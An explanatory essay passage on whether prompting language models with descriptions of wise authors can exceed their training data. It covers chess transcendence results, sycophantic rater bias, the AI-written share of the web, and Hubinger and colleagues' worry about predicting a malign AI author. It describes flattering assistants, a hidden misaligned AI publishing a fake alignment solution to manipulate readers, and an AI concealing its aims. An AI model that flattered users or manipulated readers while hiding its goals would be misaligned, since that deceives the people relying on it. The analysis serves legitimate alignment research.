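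A modest target is safer here, but it doesn't always remove the problem. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which one action always gives a reward of 1, while a gamble sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5. An agent conditioned on a reward of 1 gambles a third of the time, and its average reward is −0.17. More data would not help, because a third of the rewards of 1 in the data did come from gambling.

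Paster and colleagues instead group episodes in which the agent behaved similarly, and label each episode with the average reward of its group. Their agent then always took the safe action. In the financial example, every letter recommending the share would carry the label "lost 70%", including the 50 whose readers got rich. The method needs enough similar cases to average over, and these seldom exist for advice about a marriage or a career.

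*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch between the condition and what the developers want. If they care only about how often readers make money, conditioning on readers having made money helps, because it raises the fund's share of the letters from 50% to 91%. When the condition matches what the developers want, the method's main fault is that it changes behaviour too little.

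The choice of target also limits how far a model can improve on its data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a low target makes an agent imitate mediocre behaviour. If the target is far above anything in the data, the agent has to extrapolate, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the training objective doesn't constrain what it will do then. A prompt that asks for advice with a score of 100, when no text scored above 90, has much the same weakness as one that asks for advice from someone with an IQ of 9000.

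### Raters' approval as a measure of wisdom

If the label is supposed to mark wisdom, P(good | text) is the chance that a rater approves of the text, which depends on the rater's judgment as well as the author's. The rater judges the text instead of the author, but can still mistake a convincing portrayal of virtue for actual virtue. Castillo and colleagues' separate input would not prevent such mistakes, because it only protects the label from the prompt.

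Some labelling mistakes are predictable. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a flattering AI's replies 9% higher in quality than a less flattering AI's, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. If people like these labelled a corpus of personal advice, the top label would partly mean "tells readers that they were right". A model that predicted this data correctly would flatter its users when prompted with that label.

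Unlike a score, a written critique can explain a verdict, so a developer has some chance of spotting a bad one. But *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow even incorrect ones. Using better raters is a more direct remedy, but people with excellent judgment can't read billions of documents. A classifier trained on their ratings would have to score the rest, and it would add its own errors.

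The timing of the ratings matters too. People who rate advice on first reading are likely to reward flattery and a confident tone. If they rate it a year after acting on it, they know much more about whether it was good, but luck also affects their ratings.

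## Chess models trained only on weaker players

If the corpus ceiling holds for models that only predict human text, a prompt can at best make a model as good as the best people in its training data. Chess is convenient for testing this because players have numerical ratings based on their results, and researchers can leave every strong player out of the training data. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tests the ceiling this way. It defines "transcendence" as a model performing better than the best of the experts who produced its data.

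### Why a perfect predictor is only average

Suppose that k experts produced the data, and that fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that expert i responds to input x with output y. In chess, x is the game so far and y is the next move. If each expert is equally likely to have supplied any given response, the data follow the mixture

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x)

This is the author mixture again, with equal weights. A reward r(x, y) measures how good each output is, and R(f) is the average reward of a player who follows f. For the trained model f̂, transcendence means that R(f̂) is greater than every R(fᵢ).

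Zhang and colleagues assume unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. Training then produces f̂ = f̄, a perfect predictor. Drawing a move from f̄ is equivalent to picking an expert at random and letting them move, so the model's expected reward is the average of theirs:

R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

In this setting, a perfect predictor averages the experts it learned from, so it never outperforms the best of them when people sample from it normally, and it usually does worse. If three experts find the best move 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, the model finds it 50% of the time.

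A prompt that shifted all the weight to the third expert would raise the model to 70%, and no other fixed set of weights would do better. The proof therefore allows prompts about good authors to help substantially, but only up to the level of the best author. Zhang and colleagues note that transcendence may become possible if the weights vary with the input.

### Low temperature as a vote

Low-temperature sampling changes the result. To sample at temperature τ, a program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and at a temperature close to zero the program selects the model's most probable output almost every time.

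Suppose that in some position every player chooses the best move with probability 0.4 and each of six other moves with probability 0.1. A model trained on their games and sampled normally plays the best move 40% of the time. It does so 73% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 98% at 0.25, and always near zero, where it outperforms every player it learned from in this position.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the experts, though the winning move only needs more votes than any other. They proved that a model transcends at all sufficiently low temperatures exactly when its top choices score higher than the best expert does. A model trained on a single expert who plays perfectly except for occasional random moves meets this condition. So does a model trained on a group of experts who each play perfectly in a different kind of position and randomly elsewhere. In both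 cases, the random moves are spread over all the alternatives, so the good moves are the most common.

Now suppose that 60% of the players make the same mistake, such as taking a pawn left as bait, and the other 40% find the best move. Normal sampling still picks the best move 40% of the time, but a model at very low temperature almost always makes the mistake because it is now the most probable move. Lowering the temperature works like taking a vote, so it removes errors that differ from player to player but amplifies errors that most players share.

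A language model's temperature applies to individual tokens rather than whole decisions. The chess models in this experiment write moves one character at a time. If a queen move has a probability of 40% and four different knight moves have 15% each, the most probable first character is the N for "knight", at 60%. A model that always takes the most probable character will therefore move a knight, even though the queen move is the most probable single move.

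### The ChessFormer results

Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 50 million parameters, called ChessFormer, on games from the chess site Lichess. They made three training sets from about a billion games played in 2023, each limited to players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data recorded each game only as a string of moves and a result, without board positions, rules or player ratings. In the tests, a model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

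Each model played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a chess program. The researchers had first rated those levels at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 by having them play on Lichess against programs that imitate human players.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. On the usual rating scale, a player should score about 95% against an opponent rated 500 points lower, so the 1000 model was far better than anyone in its data. The two models exceeded the highest rating in their data only at low temperatures, as expected from the proof. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed the highest rating in its data at all.

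Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games played by the weakest model at a low temperature and compared each move with 100 moves sampled from the same model at a temperature of 1. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. A weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder, and lowering the temperature seems to remove many of those blunders.

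This is good evidence against the simplest version of the corpus ceiling, because the gap is large and the theory predicted when it would appear. But the model outperformed only the players in its data, and many people are rated well above 1500. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can produce "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising".

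The researchers also tested several language models, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, on questions about Wikipedia passages, and found that lower temperatures improved the answers. However, they compared each model only with itself at other temperatures, so the experiment doesn't show that any model outperformed the people who wrote its training data.

### Why the strongest data gave no gain

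Zhang and colleagues think that the third model failed to transcend because its data were not diverse enough. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the gap between 1500 and 2000 is not explained by random mistakes. On this view, 1500-rated players have largely stopped making the blunders that a vote can remove. They are weaker than 2000-rated players because there are things they don't understand, and many of them probably have the same gaps in understanding.

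To check the explanation, the researchers measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a million games. They used the entropy of the moves, scaled so that 0 means everyone plays the same move and 1 means every legal move is equally common. This entropy fell as the rating cutoff rose, which fits the explanation.

The check is fairly weak. Nearly every position after about move 16 is unique, so the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where many blunders presumably happen. Stronger players may also vary less because they agree on good moves. Another possible explanation is that a network this small, playing without a view of the board, might be unable to get much beyond 1500 whatever games it learns from. Training the same network on games by much stronger players would help settle this.

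A simulation in the same paper gives more direct evidence that diversity matters. Five artificial experts sorted random points into ten classes, each using a differently distorted version of the correct rule. A model trained on their labels did better than the best expert when the experts differed a lot and the temperature was low. But the experts' distortions were independent, which is the most favourable case for a vote.

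### Three routes past the authors

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe two other ways for a model to do better than its sources. To test all three ways, they replaced the names in a real database of facts with fictional ones that no model could have seen, and had simulated experts, each with part of the truth, write paragraphs about them. They then trained language models on the paragraphs and asked them to complete the facts.

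Skill denoising is the kind of voting that the chess models used. In an experiment on factual knowledge, each expert knew 20% of the facts and had independent false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts completed over 80% of the facts correctly at the lowest temperature. At a temperature of 1, accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

Skill selection means relying on different people for different subjects. It works when people who know a subject write about it more than others do. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 50% in the other's, so each scores 70% on an equal mix. If each writes 90% of the text about their own field, a perfect predictor scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%, which beats both of them without changing the temperature. It still can't beat the lawyer on a legal question, so the averaging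 argument holds for each question separately.

For two experts, Abreu and colleagues proved a necessary condition for this kind of transcendence. If g(a | x) is the probability that text on input x comes from expert a, and r_x(f_a) is that expert's average reward on x, then

E[(r_x(f_a) − r_x(f_b)) × (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

Each expert must tend to write more where they are better than the other expert. In the experiment, the facts fell into 5,000 subjects, and each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the total. With enough experts, the models were nearly always right, and accuracy rose as the experts kept more strictly to their own subjects. A prompt about a good author is a manual form of skill selection, since it specifies whose text to predict when the question alone would not.

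Skill generalization means combining facts when no single expert knows all of them. For example, one expert might know which town an inventor comes from, and another might know who founded that town. A model trained on both would have to combine the two facts to say who founded the inventor's home town. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts based on which names often appear together. Varying the wording of the training paragraphs raised this to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, accuracy exceeded 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out the step turns the task back into skill selection, because some expert knows the answer to each step.

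The models needed 80,000 training examples of two-step facts that one expert did know to reach even 34% accuracy, and accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples. They could therefore combine their sources' knowledge, but only after training on many such examples. Abreu and colleagues also say their framework does not cover "skill discovery", where a model learns something that is not in its sources in any form.

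### What carries over to moral judgment

Some moral errors resemble random blunders. One advice columnist might answer a letter about infidelity just after her own divorce, and another, in a hurry, might miss an important detail. If such errors differ in direction, the most common verdict among many advisers may be better than the usual verdict of any one of them. A model could then give steadier advice than the people it learned from. The best way to find the most common verdict is probably to sample many complete replies and count their verdicts, since each verdict can be worded in many ways. Choosing the most probable token each time could commit the model to an answer because it starts with a common phrase.

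Other moral errors are shared, because moral views spread through upbringing, religion, law and custom. People in one culture are likely to make many of the same errors, and an old corpus would contain those common in its time. Abreu and colleagues introduced skill selection partly because non-experts often share misconceptions even about facts. Suppose that 60% of the writers in a corpus recommend beating children who misbehave, and 40% advise against it. A model trained on that corpus would give the better advice 40% of the time under normal sampling and never at very low temperature. Lowering the temperature could therefore make a model's advice more conventional without making it wiser.

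A prompt can reverse this result. If writers in the minority are twice as likely as the others to have written the prompt, their share of the weight rises from 40% to 57%. A low temperature then gives their answer every time, so the prompt only has to raise their share above half. But the prompt writer needs some idea of which writers to favour. If they share the majority's view of a good parent, their description of a wise author could give the mistaken answer even more weight.

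Chess players also get feedback on their mistakes that moral writers don't. A player who keeps falling for traps loses games and rating points, so anyone choosing training data can use ratings to exclude that player's games. Researchers can also test whether a model has surpassed the players it learned from by having it play, but they have no equivalent test of whether its moral judgment has surpassed that of the people who wrote its training text.

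Skill selection depends on people writing mostly about what they know. A hospice nurse writing about the last weeks of life plausibly does this, but much of the text about prisons presumably comes from people who have never been imprisoned. A prompt that specifies a former prisoner as the author could help.

Skill generalization might go further. Suppose one writer in the corpus argues that causing pain always needs a justification, and a biologist elsewhere reports that octopuses feel pain. A model could combine these claims into an objection to a way of cooking octopus that neither writer had considered. Moral criticism often works like this. However, in the experiment with invented facts, the two facts together determined the answer. In ethics, a reader who dislikes the conclusion can reject the principle instead, and a model that predicts people will sometimes predict that rejection.

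### Predicting people and being them

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a person can be much harder than being that person. Anyone can make up a string of nonsense words, but a mind that heard the first few and gave the correct next word a 20% chance would need an extraordinary understanding of the speaker. The corpus ceiling sounds plausible partly because prediction seems no harder than being the person predicted.

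Some of his other examples concern the order of the text. A web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Its author chose the primes first and multiplied them, which is easy, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor the product to predict them. Similarly, scientists observe an outcome before writing the results section of a paper, while the model has to predict it. People may also spend days revising a passage that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation for each token.

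This is consistent with the proof about perfect predictors, which concerns a model's output. In Yudkowsky's comparison, an actress who can guess a man's mistakes will make the same mistakes when she plays him, but she need not be as prone to error as he is. Likewise, a chess model that predicted weak players perfectly would blunder as often as they do under normal sampling, however much it had learned about the game.

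The examples show that the ceiling applies to text and not directly to people. In the proof, an "expert" is whatever process produced output y after input x. For the list of primes, that process is always right, although the page's author might be unable to factor the same numbers. A perfect predictor would give the correct factors to anyone who typed in a product. Something similar could help with judgment. A memoir may describe a decision and then what came of it thirty years later. A model that predicted many such memoirs well would have better foresight than their authors had when they decided, though authors also choose which consequences to mention.

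Several readers objected to Yudkowsky's statement that a GPT model's training task is harder than being a human, pointing out that people also face tasks that can be done better than any human does them, such as predicting the world around them. The narrower claim that training continues to reward better predictions after a model reaches human level is sound. It doesn't show how far any real network will get, and Yudkowsky wrote that GPT-4 was still less smart than a human in many ways.

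### The "max human" limit

Hubinger and colleagues call the level of ability at which their method stops working "max human". It roughly covers any task that a group of highly capable people could finish in about five years under perfect conditions, so it is above the level of the best authors in the corpus.

This limits what people can safely ask for, though a predictor might well be capable of more. Beyond this limit, an AI is a more likely author than a human, as is already true of a very strong game of chess. Hubinger and colleagues recommend trying increasingly ambitious prompts, measuring the quality of the results, and stopping when it no longer improves, because a more ambitious prompt would then add risk without producing better work.

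Predicting humans also has drawbacks below the limit. A model often solves a hard problem by writing out smaller steps, and the best steps may differ for an AI and a person. If the model has to divide the problem as a person would, it may get stuck on steps that are easy for people but hard for it. Hubinger and colleagues considered this a serious problem. They were less worried that the model would waste capacity on predicting details such as synonyms and formatting, because a prompt can specify many of those in advance.

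AI systems have since solved problems that human experts had failed to solve. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematical problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and only 21% were counterexamples, so most of the results needed a general proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof has 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes the leading systems as superhuman at solving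 open problems in mathematics.

These results don't contradict the proof of Zhang and colleagues, which applies to a model that only predicts its data and is sampled normally. Claude has had post-training, and mathematicians can select among a model's attempts. If a model writes a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts, 5,000 attempts have a 99% chance of including at least one correct proof. A checking program can then pick it out, which supplies information that was not in the corpus.

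The results matter for whether pure conditioning can compete with other methods. Hubinger and colleagues hoped it could match them up to the maximum human level. Perhaps an ideal group could have proved the Riemann hypothesis in five years, but mathematicians had been trying since the nineteenth century, so a prompt that introduced a human proof would have described a very unlikely document. Developers who reward a model for correct proofs don't have to make such a document believable, so a company whose model only predicted human mathematicians would probably have fallen behind. Its disadvantage might be smaller for moral advice, because its competitors have no program that can check whether advice is wise.

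## When the likeliest author is an AI

Hubinger and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 the title "The future of AI" and had it write the article. The model produced a few balanced paragraphs about job losses and misuse, with advice to stay informed, and ended with "This article was written by an AI writer." Because they had sampled at temperature zero, they inferred from the last line that the model assigned most of its probability to an AI author by the end of the article.

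The sample is weak evidence for this. OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to call itself an AI. When the researchers put "This article was written by" directly under the title, the model named the author as Sophia, a name shared by many women and a well-known humanoid robot. The predicted author may have changed because the article the model had just written read like AI text, or because that phrase is typical of AI-written articles when it comes at the bottom of a page. The researchers could reproduce the sample on the same day but got different text later, so OpenAI had probably changed the model in between.

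The worry doesn't depend on this example. If a model predicts that an AI most likely wrote the prompt, it will continue as that AI would, even if the prompt writer had a human author in mind. Hubinger and colleagues expected this to happen more often over time, for two reasons. As AI systems publish more, they write a larger share of any new corpus, so any given document is more likely to be theirs. And as AI systems improve, good work becomes evidence of an AI author. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game most likely came from two exceptional human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a program. In mathematics, since the AI proofs of 2026, a prompt that opens with a new proof of a famous conjecture is no longer clear evidence of a human author.

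### How much of the web AI has written

The first of these causes can be roughly measured. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from the July 2026 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training data. The detector Open Pangram found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10% of them. Over the first half of 2026, the rate was about 10% on .com pages, 4.6% on .org pages, and about 1% on .edu and .gov pages.

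Many of the sampled pages are older than ChatGPT. Among pages published since its release in November 2022, the share was 35%. But Pew Research Center, which published the study, notes that only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and that these are not a random subset of the web.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, also found 35%, using websites saved by the Internet Archive. The match is partly a coincidence, because their figure is for sites that were new in mid-2025, while Pew's covers everything published over more than three and a half years. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that they also tested six common beliefs about how AI text affects the web and found statistical support for only two: that the range of meaning is narrowing and that the tone is becoming more positive.

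The highest estimate comes from the digital marketing agency Graphite, whose *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* put AI's share of new English-language articles at about 50%, where it has stayed since early 2025. Graphite counted only articles and listicles with a publication date and at least 100 words, the sort of page that companies publish in bulk to attract visitors. It drew its sample from Common Crawl, which some paywalled sites block (Axios, *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*), so the sample probably contains too little human writing.

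In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated the AI-generated share of web pages of every age and language. Using 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, they put it at 24% in August 2026, rising by about 8 percentage points a year. This is compatible with Graphite's plateau. If half of all new articles are by AI and most older pages aren't, the overall share keeps growing while the share of new articles stays level.

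Their estimate is the only one of these that corrects for detector error throughout. If m is the true share of AI text, s is the fraction of AI texts that the detector catches, and f is the fraction of human texts that it wrongly flags, then

flagged share = s × m + f × (1 − m)

Visokay and colleagues estimated the false-positive rate, f, from pages collected before 2022, when almost any flag had to be wrong. They estimated the detection rate, s, from collections of text whose origin they knew. Open Pangram detected about 73% of the fully AI-generated English text.

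With that figure, Pew's 10% flagged and its false alarm rate of about 1%, the equation gives a true share of only about 13%. Visokay and colleagues estimate 33% for English-only pages, so correcting for errors explains little of the gap. They excluded pages with less than 500 characters of main text, which removed 42% of the archive. They also seem to have made the detector more sensitive, since it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. Part of the disagreement may be over how much AI editing makes a page count as AI text.

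The detectors are least reliable on scientific writing that imitates a particular author. Epoch AI, a research group, had three recent models write passages in the style of particular authors after reading five samples of each author's work. Three commercial detectors missed 10% to 18% of these passages overall, and 24% to 29% of those in scientific writing. They caught nearly all the AI text that came from a plain request. Estimates based on these detectors therefore probably undercount AI text that closely imitates careful researchers.

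These figures don't measure the share of AI text in a training corpus, because developers filter and reweight what they collect. They seldom publish the result. A prompt also leads the model to predict a particular kind of page, so the web-wide average is only a starting point for estimating how likely the author is to be an AI.

### From a share of the web to a guess about the author

Suppose a prompt has a feature that is 20 times as likely in AI text as in human text. The factor of 20 is invented, since nobody has measured it for real prompts. If AIs wrote 10% of similar pages, the odds of an AI author start at 1 to 9, and the feature raises them to 20 to 9, a probability of 69%. If AIs wrote only 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 20 to 99, a probability of 17%.

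| Pages most like the prompt | AI share | AI share given the feature |
|---|---|---|
| .edu or .gov pages, uncorrected | 1% | 17% |
| .edu or .gov pages, corrected | 6% | 56% |
| English pages of any age, uncorrected | 10% | 69% |
| Pages of any age and language, corrected | 24% | 86% |
| Dated pages since ChatGPT | 35% | 92% |
| New articles | 50% | 95% |

On university and government pages, whether the more likely author is a human or an AI depends on whether we use the Pew estimate or the corrected one. For new articles, even a feature only twice as likely to appear in AI text would raise the probability of an AI author to 67%.

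Evidence can also lower the probability that the author is an AI. A detail that is ten times as likely in human text as in AI text would bring the 69% back down to 18%. A date of 2015 would bring it close to zero if the model treated the date as reliable.

Prompts that describe wise authors are probably more exposed to this problem than most. In 2015, a long, patient answer to a stranger's question, with sensible caveats, usually came from a conscientious person with time to spare, but now it could also have come from a chatbot. Having a chatbot draft the prompt can make this worse. Bestvater and colleagues found that words such as "delve" and "testament" have more than doubled in use on the web since 2023, and that em dashes have become about twice as common. A model that has learned these patterns would also detect them in a prompt.

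Predicting an AI author may do little harm for many questions, since a good assistant answers factual questions better than most web pages do. It matters more when the prompt writer wants a human's judgment, or wants work better than any assistant has produced.

### The malign author

Hubinger and colleagues worried more about an AI that wants to manipulate its readers than about ordinary AI authors. Suppose someone prompts a model for a full solution to the alignment problem, dated one year ahead. People are very unlikely to find a solution that soon, but a misaligned, superhuman AI could easily publish something that looked like one, to influence whoever read it. If the model assigns a higher probability to this explanation than to a human breakthrough, it will predict the manipulative document.

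This danger comes almost entirely from asking for something people are unlikely to write, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 100,000 chance that a powerful malign AI already exists in secret, and such an AI would certainly produce whatever document the prompt describes. If people have a 1 in a million chance of producing it, the malign AI is ten times as likely to be the author, a probability of 91%. If the prompt asks only for a good paper, which people have a 1 in 100 chance of producing, the probability of a malign author is about 0.1%.

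A model can predict text by a malign AI even if its training corpus contains none. It only has to assign some probability to such an author, and every improbable thing in the prompt then makes that author a better explanation. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect models to predict malign superintelligent AI before any exists. A model can do this without being superintelligent itself. They compare it to a human researcher who is trying as hard as possible to write what a malign superintelligence would write. Following that person's advice would be foolish, even though the person is no cleverer than other researchers.

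They also conclude that conditioning would do nothing to lower the overall risk, because it would work only where the future was probably going to be safe anyway. Asking a model about the future is fairly safe when misaligned AI is unlikely to arise, but dangerous when misaligned AI is likely, which is when people most need the help.

This is a serious argument, but it depends on some strong assumptions. One is that the malign AI would produce exactly the document that the prompt describes. It would have to know what people will ask their models and care enough to arrange it. If it did so in one case out of 1,000, its probability in the example would fall from 91% to about 1%. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this effect in a footnote. They also assume, for the sake of caution, that reading one such document is always fatal. A model can't write manipulation more skilful than its own abilities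 allow, so this seems too pessimistic for weak models, though it may be reasonable for the very capable ones they had in mind. They offer no experiment in which a model predicted a malign author, and their article by "an AI writer" is bland advice about staying informed.

### Ways to keep the malign author out

A prompt can describe a world in which AI has made little progress, perhaps because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips or because funding for AI research has collapsed. Hubinger and colleagues consider a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough alignment researchers alive to work for decades without competition from AI. Such events have to be likely enough that the model accepts them, but they don't have to be desirable.

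In the example, suppose the model gives such a war a 1 in 1,000 chance, and gives the surviving researchers a 1 in 10 chance of solving alignment. The probability of the human explanation then rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. Even if the hidden AI could also fake the news of the war, the probability that it is the author drops from 91% to 9%.

This remedy is limited because no future event can remove an AI that already exists. Once the human explanation becomes less likely than 1 in 100,000, the hidden AI is more likely again. These probabilities are the model's own estimates. If the model has learned enough about international politics to assign nuclear war a near-zero probability, a prompt that seemed cautious to its writer could be reckless.

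Training a model only on old text to predict the past would lower the minimum probability it assigns to a hidden AI author. Removing AI text from the corpus might teach a model never to predict an AI author, but the filter would have to be nearly perfect, and a malign AI could still get humans to write text of its choosing.

Another approach is to allow that the author may be an AI and try to make it a trustworthy one. The prompt could say that all the major laboratories have agreed to build AI by some safer method, with more testing and better coordination than in the real world. The prompt writer has to know of a safer method, however, and someone who knows one could simply use it. The approach still has some value because a prompt can describe a level of cooperation between laboratories that nobody can bring about. But if the model assigns the method no chance of working, a report of its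 success suggests a mistake or a deception. Hubinger and colleagues think the approach works better as a backup. A prompt meant to exclude AI altogether can add that any AI would have been built by the safer method, in case the exclusion fails.

Developers could also split a large problem into small ones and give each to a separate run of the model. Each run would predict only a short period, which leaves little time for a new and dangerous AI to appear. The runs have to be parallel. If one run's results go into the next run's prompt, that prompt will contain a year's worth of research that appeared overnight, which is less likely than the same research appearing over a year.

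Repeated runs can also increase the risk of failure. If each run independently has a 1% chance of predicting a malign author, 100 runs have a 63% chance of predicting one at least once. If the 1% instead reflects only the developers' uncertainty about whether the model assigns a high probability to malign AI, the runs are either all safe or all unsafe, and the total risk stays at 1%. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for a real model.

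The simplest remedy is to ask for no more than the model can do, which rules out prompting for a full solution to alignment until a model could write one. Asking first how to condition models well is also safer, because people are more likely to make progress on that question than to solve alignment. The prompt writer would still need some reason to think that the model was predicting a human author when it produced the answer.

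Hubinger and colleagues considered restricting a model's output to proofs that a computer can check, so that it would matter less who the author was. They expected little from this, because people know how to check very few of the things they want from AI. Recent successes in mathematics show that the approach is more useful there than they expected.

### Ordinary assistants as the likely AI author

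In 2023, people arguing about AI authors had to imagine what those authors would be like. There is now a great deal of real AI text, most of it from commercial assistants trained to be helpful and harmless. Graphite says that many companies have explored publishing AI-written content because it costs far less than paying writers. If an ordinary web page seems to be written by an AI, a model should mostly predict an assistant of this kind. Such an author would be polite and rather bland, with no plan to manipulate anyone.

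A well-behaved assistant could also explain exceptional work. In the example, humans had a 1 in a million chance of producing the solution, and a hidden malign AI had 1 in 100,000. If a well-behaved AI had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the probability of a malign author would fall from 91% to about 1%. The second cause that Hubinger and colleagues describe can therefore favour safety, because excellent work becomes evidence of a trustworthy AI as trustworthy systems become more capable.

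Some evidence suggests that models learn what an AI is like from text about existing assistants. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that nearly all early chat models said they were ChatGPT, and suggests that ChatGPT was their only evidence of what a real AI assistant was like. Some newer models still name a competitor. All of these models are post-trained, so they show which AI a model tends to predict once it is already predicting an AI.

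This reply makes the severe version much less likely for everyday prompts, but it is less reassuring for ambitious ones. A well-behaved assistant and a misaligned one hiding its aims would publish much the same text, so the corpus gives a model little basis for telling them apart. Whether the model predicts that the AI systems of 2030 will be trustworthy depends on what it has inferred about the world, which a prompt writer cannot easily find out. Accepting the reply also means giving up much of the strategy's purpose, because someone who wanted a wise human's judgment gets an assistant's instead, with any fault its developers failed to remove, such as a tendency to flatter.

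### Whether base models write as AIs

All of these calculations are about ideal predictors. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) measured how often real base models speak as an AI in the first person. She gave the models ten statements about having an inner life, each presented in five ways, including as a plain question and as part of a story about a chatbot. She repeated this at many points during training, collecting 1,250 continuations each time.

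The finished base version of OLMo 2, with about a billion parameters, spoke as an AI in 1.8% of continuations, compared with 33.8% after post-training. Across pretraining, 74% of the cases came from the prompt that asked for a story about a chatbot, and the model spoke as an AI in only 0.8% of its continuations of the plain question. The base model wrote about AI much more often than it spoke as one, using phrases like "the chatbot replied" in 29% of its continuations. Pythia, an older base model, spoke as an AI in 62 of 42,500 continuations, and Šekrst judged all 62 to be accidents.

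The training data largely explain this. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of Pythia's corpus. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close relative of OLMo 2's pretraining corpus, and about 2,700 times per billion in the example dialogues used for post-training. Šekrst expected OLMo 2 to learn the habit from chatbot transcripts on the web, but the rate levelled off early in pretraining and stayed low through the rest of its four trillion tokens.

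Larger models gave similar results. Lu and colleagues also took the assistant direction from post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and added it to the internal activity of the corresponding base models. When these base models completed sentences about their own purpose and character, they tended to describe helpful kinds of human. The direction seems to become associated with being an AI mostly during post-training.

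This is fairly good news for the strategy, but the measurements have two gaps. First, OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 are not recent models, and they learned from text collected before the fastest growth in AI writing. Second, saying "I am an AI" is a narrow test. Most AI-written articles carry a human name or no name, so a model that predicted their author perfectly would rarely mention being an AI. A base model could take on an assistant's style and opinions without showing up in Šekrst's count.

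A related danger is that a model could recognise its own writing. By the end of a long answer, most of the text it is continuing is its own, even if a human wrote the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues worried that a model which noticed this would start predicting itself. Almost any output would then be a correct prediction, so it would be hard to know what the model would write. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that some post-trained models can identify text they have generated, but base models cannot. It attributes this ability to the models recognising the assistant character that post-training creates. A base model might still notice that an AI wrote a text without recognising the text as its own, as text-davinci-002 may have done with its article.

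When a prompt does introduce an AI, a base model will play one, but its output varies a lot. In an informal test, the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 continued the opening of a conversation with a future assistant such as GPT-5 or Claude-5. Many of the continuations were incoherent. Others were ordinary questions and answers, and some showed a chatbot praising whatever vague theory the user proposed. A few contained theatrical villains who seemed to come from films. A prompt that mentions AI may therefore lead the model to imitate fictional AIs as well as real assistants.

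The format of a prompt may matter as much as its content. When Šekrst removed the chat-formatting markers from prompts to the post-trained OLMo 2, the share of continuations written in the voice of an AI fell from 33.8% to 5.2%. Someone who wants the model to predict a human author will probably do better with a prompt that reads like the opening of a letter or an article than with one that looks like a chat.

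## A model trained only on text from before 1931

If no AI had written any of a model's training text, the model would have less reason to predict an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues considered training only on text from the past, or using newer text and filtering out everything that an AI wrote.

### Old text or filtered text

Training on old text makes a hidden malign AI a less likely author, because such an AI was much less plausible when that text was written. In the earlier example, the probability that a malign AI was the author was 91%. That would drop to 0.1% if the corpus ended early enough to cut the chance that such an AI exists from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion.

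The main objection is that developers would have to give up all recent text, and the model could answer fewer useful questions. Training only on very old text also lowers the probability the model assigns to a human author. If the corpus describes no computing machines, a paper on AI safety is a bizarre document regardless of who wrote it.

Filtering out AI-written text, instead of cutting the corpus off at a date, keeps recent human writing. The model would see a lot of writing about AI but none by an AI, and might learn that its "camera" never records AI text. This could protect better than giving AI authors a low probability, because no evidence in a prompt can raise a probability of exactly zero. But the filter would have to be nearly perfect, a malign AI could get people to write for it, and nobody knows how to control which rule a model learns from a clean corpus.

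### Talkie and its modern twin

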